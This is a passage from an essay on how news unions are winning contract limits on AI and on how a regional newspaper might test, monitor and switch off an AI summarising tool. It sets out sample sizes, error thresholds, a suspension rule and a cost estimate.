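More than three dozen NewsGuild contracts now include terms on AI, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Some require training, which the union considers especially important where members could face discipline for misusing AI. The agreement at the publisher Ziff Davis requires editorial review by humans with editing responsibilities, Nieman Lab reported. Technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days and won, among other things, a committee to discuss the effects of generative AI. Some of these staff build the tools, so the committee could bring specialists' own doubts to managers. But the contract provides for meetings only twice a year, if the union asks, and a committee that discusses a tool after its launch could easily become a formality.

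The union's News Not Slop campaign, launched in December 2025, demanded that AI assist journalists rather than create original work, and that journalists have the final say in what their employers publish. In November 2026, the union's president, Jon Schleuss, was still urging publishers to "focus on humans that are telling stories and holding power to account" (Tameez (2026), in *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). The final say over published work is valuable, but it doesn't cover decisions about tools.

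Members have also pressed their case locally. Staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of the newspapers that printed the invented reading list, approved a three-year contract with new limits on AI in October 2026, according to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. In Ohio, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier withheld their bylines for 14 days to keep their names off stories featuring a chatbot that USA TODAY Co. was adding to their websites (Editor & Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*). Withholding a byline leaves the chatbot in place, but it stops the employer from using a reporter's name to vouch for something the reporter has not examined.

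Most journalists don't have this option. About one in six journalists employed at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. In newsrooms without a union, managers would have to grant the authority themselves.

### Adopting a summarising tool

Suppose a regional newspaper wants to put AI-written summaries at the top of about 1,000 articles a month, with an editor reviewing each one. The numbers here are invented, and a real newsroom would choose its own.

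The editor-in-chief asks two desk editors and a court reporter to write the requirements during working hours. They define a serious error as an invented fact, a false accusation, or a missing reply or denial whose absence changes the meaning. A data scientist then records the model, its instructions and the vendor's terms on customer data, and lists what nobody has examined. The record covers what editors can't learn from the summaries, such as whether the vendor keeps the newspaper's unpublished drafts.

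The desk editors draw 300 past articles at random and don't show them to the product team, which might otherwise adjust the tool to do well on those articles. They make sure the sample includes some articles from the past few weeks, which the model can't have seen in training. Two journalists separately compare each summary with its article. If each finds 80% of the serious errors, and they don't tend to miss the same ones, together they find 96%.

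Before anyone sees a result, the editor-in-chief signs a rule that the newspaper will not adopt the tool if it makes three or more serious errors. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date to meet can decide that four is acceptable. The table compares this rule with an informal trial of 20 articles, in which the newspaper adopts the tool if nobody sees a serious error. The comparison assumes that the readers find every error.

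| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing with 300 articles | Chance of passing with 20 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 81% | 90% |
| 1% | 42% | 82% |
| 2% | 6% | 67% |
| 5% | Under 0.01% | 36% |

If a tool has a 2% error rate, the editors who review its summaries would have 20 serious errors to catch every month. Such a tool passes the informal trial two times out of three. It nearly always fails the larger test, but so do more than half of tools with a 1% error rate. A newspaper that wants to reject fewer of those better tools can test more articles.

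An average can also hide a weakness in one kind of story, so the editors add 50 difficult articles, such as court reports and stories about disputes with several sides. If the tool fails on court reports, the newspaper doesn't use it for them. Someone counts how many of the 350 summaries leave out the response of a person facing criticism.

Staff test the tool's off switch before launch. Once the tool is running, the duty editor may switch it off at any hour without asking the product team, and only the editor-in-chief may switch it back on. Any reporter can tell the duty editor about a fault, and the duty editor replies within a day, because people stop reporting faults if nothing happens.

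Every two weeks, two journalists check 50 new summaries before editing, and the newspaper suspends the tool if they find two serious errors. If the tool's error rate had jumped to 10%, this check would lead to a suspension about 97% of the time. It would wrongly suspend a tool with a 0.5% error rate only about 3% of the time, but it would catch a rise to 2% only about a quarter of the time. The newspaper therefore repeats the full test on fresh articles twice a year, and whenever the model or its instructions change. The contract should require the vendor to announce such changes.

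| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Journalists write the requirements | Li and colleagues' workshop suggests that they can; no evidence yet that it leads to better tools |
| A record of what specialists did and didn't examine | Proposal, similar to the BBC's decision logs |
| Claim-by-claim comparison with the source | Hagar and colleagues used it and found faults that citation checks missed |
| 300 articles, and three errors stop adoption | Proposal; the probabilities are arithmetic, the tolerance is an editorial choice |
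| Counting omissions across many summaries | Fletcher and Lindskow recommend looking for patterns; no published results |
| The duty editor can suspend the tool | Proposal; the Politico case shows how slow the alternative can be |
| Fortnightly checks | Factchequeado does them; no published results |
| Full retest twice a year and after changes | Proposal |

At six minutes per reading, a full test of 350 articles with two readers takes 70 hours, and each fortnightly check takes ten. With two full tests a year, testing takes about 33 hours a month, and reviewing the month's 1,000 summaries takes another 100. If the tool saves ten minutes of writing per summary, the newspaper gains about 33 hours a month after testing and review. If it saves eight, the newspaper gains nothing and would do better to let its journalists write the summaries.
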